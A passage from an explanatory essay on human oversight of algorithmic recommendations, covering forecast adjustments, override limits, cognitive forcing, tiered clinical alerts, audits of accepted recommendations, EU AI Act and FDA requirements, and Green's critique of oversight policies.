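The advantage disappears if the manager reads the sales history with perfect consistency, because a complete forecast then contains no extra noise. It also shrinks if the manager judges private facts badly. If the manager's estimates for the school order and similar events have a random error of 40 coats, the two methods leave errors of about 18.3 and 17.9. Ibrahim and colleagues proved similar results for their own models, and their experiments with students and online workers supported those results. Balakrishnan and colleagues found in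 their demand experiment that steering people towards this way of thinking also helped.

People seem fairly good at judging extra facts when their relationship to the outcome is simple. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews an experiment on soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach, in which participants paid more attention to temperature when it was a better predictor. In another experiment, business students made good use of correct rumours and quickly identified false ones, although a false rumour made them briefly discount the next true one. People did worse when the relationship was nonlinear. If ten extra degrees matter much more on a warm day than on a cold one, it may be better to ask people for the temperature and let the algorithm work out its effect.

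This design works only if users know what information the algorithm has already used, so they need to see its inputs. It also takes the final decision away from them. That may be acceptable for decisions about coats, but a doctor who is legally responsible for a prescription can't submit an adjustment and let the software make the final decision.

### Limiting how far people can adjust

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may abandon it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants change an algorithm's forecasts by a limited amount. Those participants were much more likely to use the algorithm than those who could not change its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the allowed change made little difference, so participants apparently cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

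Sele and Chugunova found a smaller effect in the same direction, although they didn't limit how much participants could adjust the recommendation. Participants chose the model over another person 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation, and 73% when they could change it. Those who could change it were also more confident in their final predictions, even though these were less accurate.

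Whether to let people adjust a model's forecasts depends on how many would use the model without that option. In the admissions task from Dietvorst's earlier research, the model was off by 22.6 percentiles and people by 28.6. If half of the staff use the model when they can't adjust it, the average error is 25.6. If allowing adjustments makes forecasts based on the model 0.6 percentiles worse, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, more than about 56% of staff must use the model for the average error to fall.

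A limit also blocks good overrides. Suppose the shop manager can change forecasts by at most ten coats. In a normal week, the limit reduces the manager's mistake from 20 coats to 10. In the week of the school order, the forecast can't go above 150, although the shop needs 200. The shop could let the manager exceed the limit by naming a specific fact that a colleague could check, such as the order. A fixed limit would be unwise for drug doses or fire alarms, where a person is there mainly to make the rare large correction.

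Limits can also apply to a choice between categories. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that use *conformal prediction*. Such a system produces a set of answers that includes the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one in the set, and a person picks from the set if there are several.

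Researchers found that restricting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. But in up to 5% of cases the set doesn't include the right answer, and the person can't choose it even if they know it. That limit is an average, so the set may omit the right answer much more often for an unusual group of patients.

Another option is to withhold advice in some cases, as in the hiring game. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did receive.

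### Making people think before they see the advice

Someone who sees a recommendation before thinking about the problem may look only for reasons to agree with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people engage with a problem before they accept an answer. Participants chose which ingredients to replace in meals to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

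These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction might reject the most effective ones. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help less.

The timing of advice also mattered in a simulated court. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy, especially when they saw it before making their own judgement.

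A newer experiment in hiring tried a different exercise, a test designed to detect unconscious associations. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to pick three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were equally qualified. Simulated AI recommendations favoured candidates of particular races, and participants tended to reproduce the bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants took the test first. Most of it remained, and the researchers measured it immediately after the test, when participants were most likely to have the test in mind.

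Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation has a drawback when the AI is usually right, because they may defend their first answer against good advice. It also takes time. Suppose the extra step takes 30 seconds per recommendation, and across 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, it helps users catch 20 more errors. The step then takes 30,000 seconds in total, or 25 minutes for each extra error caught. A hospital might readily accept that for cancer scans but not for paperwork reminders. It could require an answer first only where errors are common or serious, provided it can identify those cases in advance.

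### Ranking and filtering alerts

Forcing people to think about every alert would not work in a hospital where most alerts are irrelevant, but hospitals can rank alerts by severity so that only the dangerous ones interrupt a doctor. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two US medical centres whose software used the same knowledge base. One centre divided its alerts into three levels, and the other showed them all in much the same way.

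Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the centre with severity levels and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the software at the first centre blocked those orders and doctors couldn't override it, so the 100% doesn't show that they chose to comply. The study also wasn't a randomised trial, and the two centres had different doctors and patients.

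Blocking an order can be dangerous. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors who got the new alert did not reorder the drug in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Doctors had good reason to override the alert for those patients, but the design prevented them from doing so, so the higher acceptance rate did not prove that care was better.

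More recently, Penda's traffic-light warnings in Nairobi also used ranking without ever blocking a decision, but unresolved warnings became less common only after Penda had made other changes too.

Filtering uses the patient's data to remove irrelevant alerts. In Birmingham, removing the allergy alerts for patients who had received the drug since the hospital recorded the allergy would spare doctors about 53,000 alerts. Doctors followed only about 1.1% of alerts like these, or roughly 580. The hospital should check those 580 cases before switching the alerts off. If doctors stopped a harmful drug in even a few, the filter needs an exception for severe reactions. A filter also depends on accurate records, because a wrong entry that now causes a needless alert could make the filter hide a necessary one.

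### Using overrides to correct the system

A well-kept record of overrides can show which facts a system repeatedly lacks. Sun and colleagues (2022, cited in McLaughlin and Spiess) tested this idea at the Chinese company Alibaba's warehouses. An algorithm recommended a box for each order, but workers sometimes chose a bigger one. Some had information the algorithm lacked, for instance that an item wouldn't fold as assumed, while others found the recommended packing too difficult.

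The researchers trained a model on past overrides to predict when a worker would want a bigger box. They then revised the algorithm to recommend the bigger box from the start in those cases, and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Among the packages the revision targeted, workers switched to a bigger box 23.8% of the time with the new version and 29.5% with the old one, and packing took 4.5% less time with the new version.

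This worked partly because copying a mistaken override did little harm beyond wasting some cardboard. Copying judges' overrides in the mid-Atlantic bail system would have been much worse, since most of them lowered accuracy, and an algorithm trained on them could learn to treat the lack of a telephone as a sign of risk. An organisation therefore needs to find out which overrides were right before it uses them as training data. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations review overrides for bias and use what they learn to improve the AI.

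A log that records only that someone clicked "override" doesn't show reviewers what that person saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a contributor's post on the European Commission's Futurium website, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital should be able to show what the clinician saw, including the confidence score, the model version and the available context. Because software changes, a recommendation that looks sensible in the current version may have come with a misleading score in the old one.

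The hospital menus discussed earlier show how badly recording reasons can go. A better form might include the question "What does the system not know about this patient?" and let the clinician leave the answer blank. Blank answers would be more useful than false ones, and a specific answer would give engineers something to add. No trial cited here has tested such a form, so its benefits are uncertain. Monitoring may also make decisions less visible. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the organisation. Staff who dislike explaining an override might change the inputs until they get the recommendation they want.

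### Auditing the recommendations people accept

Even a perfect override log leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. In an invented audit, a system made 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations last year, and staff overrode 1,200. Reviewers check 150 of these overrides and find that the recommendation was wrong in 60, or 40%. They also check 200 of the 8,800 accepted recommendations and find 10 wrong, or 5%. Applying these rates to all the cases gives:

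| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (8,800) | 8,360 | 440 |
| Overridden (1,200) | 720 | 480 |

The 440 missed errors would never appear in an override log. Managers who looked only at overrides would know about 480 errors and might conclude that the system was wrong 4.8% of the time. The better estimate is 9.2%, or 920 errors, about half of which staff caught.

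The audit also shows that overrides increased the number of wrong final decisions. Staff followed 440 wrong recommendations and rejected 720 right ones, making 1,160 wrong decisions, compared with 920 if they had accepted every recommendation. Because staff rejected 720 right recommendations to avoid 480 wrong ones, the overrides were worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation was more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

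Ten errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 2.7% to 9%, or 240 to 790 missed errors. Reviewers would need to check about 800 accepted cases to halve the width of that range. At ten minutes a case, the original 350 reviews take about 58 hours and the larger audit about 158. An organisation can save time by sampling more heavily where errors are likely or serious, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the totals.

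Reviewers should also reach their own judgement before they see the recommendation, since they are as likely as anyone to follow it. They need the facts that staff had at the time, which the panel that judged the Kenyan clinicians' overrides may have lacked. For decisions about bail or hiring, reviewers may never learn the right answer.

Another way to measure missed errors is to show staff recommendations known to be wrong. If they catch 26 out of 50, their detection rate is about 52%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases in training. It also says that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures their speed. Judged on speed alone, a worker who stops to investigate a doubtful case will look less productive than one who approves everything. Planting wrong recommendations in live work is riskier, and a hospital would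 need to ensure that they were stopped before they reached a patient. Staff who know about the planted cases may also become more suspicious, which could lead them to override more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop the system. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August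 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable overseers to be aware of this bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness alone may not achieve much. Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, so a provider could supply an override button and a warning without showing that either works.

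Under US law, software that gives clinicians recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Software can meet the review condition even if clinicians don't carry out the review. A list of reasons might satisfy the condition and still make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, as written explanations did in several experiments.

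### Critics of oversight rules and a reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, because the policies rely on that oversight anyway, they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. For example, if an algorithm wrongly cuts someone's benefits, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, even if the caseworker had two minutes to review it and no way to spot the error.

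Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they think Green's critics and supporters both need a clearer account of when it works. They point to cases in which operators did catch automated errors, and they propose four conditions for effective oversight:

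- the person can change the system or its effects
- the person knows enough about the situation and the available options
- the person can pay attention and act on their decisions
- the person wants to reduce the risk

These conditions help explain why the trials turned out differently. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change any prediction but couldn't tell which ones were badly wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew the AI used gender, but their pay gave them a reason to follow the AI. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours may meet every condition except attention. The child welfare staff who resisted the faulty scores had relevant information and the power to act on it. Lee and colleagues cite another encouraging case, an advising programme at Georgia State University in which about two thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly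 drew on context the algorithm lacked.

The reply doesn't fully answer Green, because an agency can claim to meet all four conditions without checking that it does. It also barely addresses people who meet the conditions and still make decisions worse, as some confident and well-meaning judges presumably did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) deals with this by counting the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those it removes. It also notes that several people and organisations can share oversight. One person might judge individual cases while another audits the pattern across them, which would help with errors that don't show up in any single decision.

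Some supporters of oversight agree with Green that organisations should have to prove it works. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers argued that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. They reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. But a single test before launch could mislead in either direction. In Nairobi, the warnings made little difference at first and became useful after months of changes, so they would have failed an early test. Another alert might pass because doctors read it carefully in its first week, but they might ignore it a year later.
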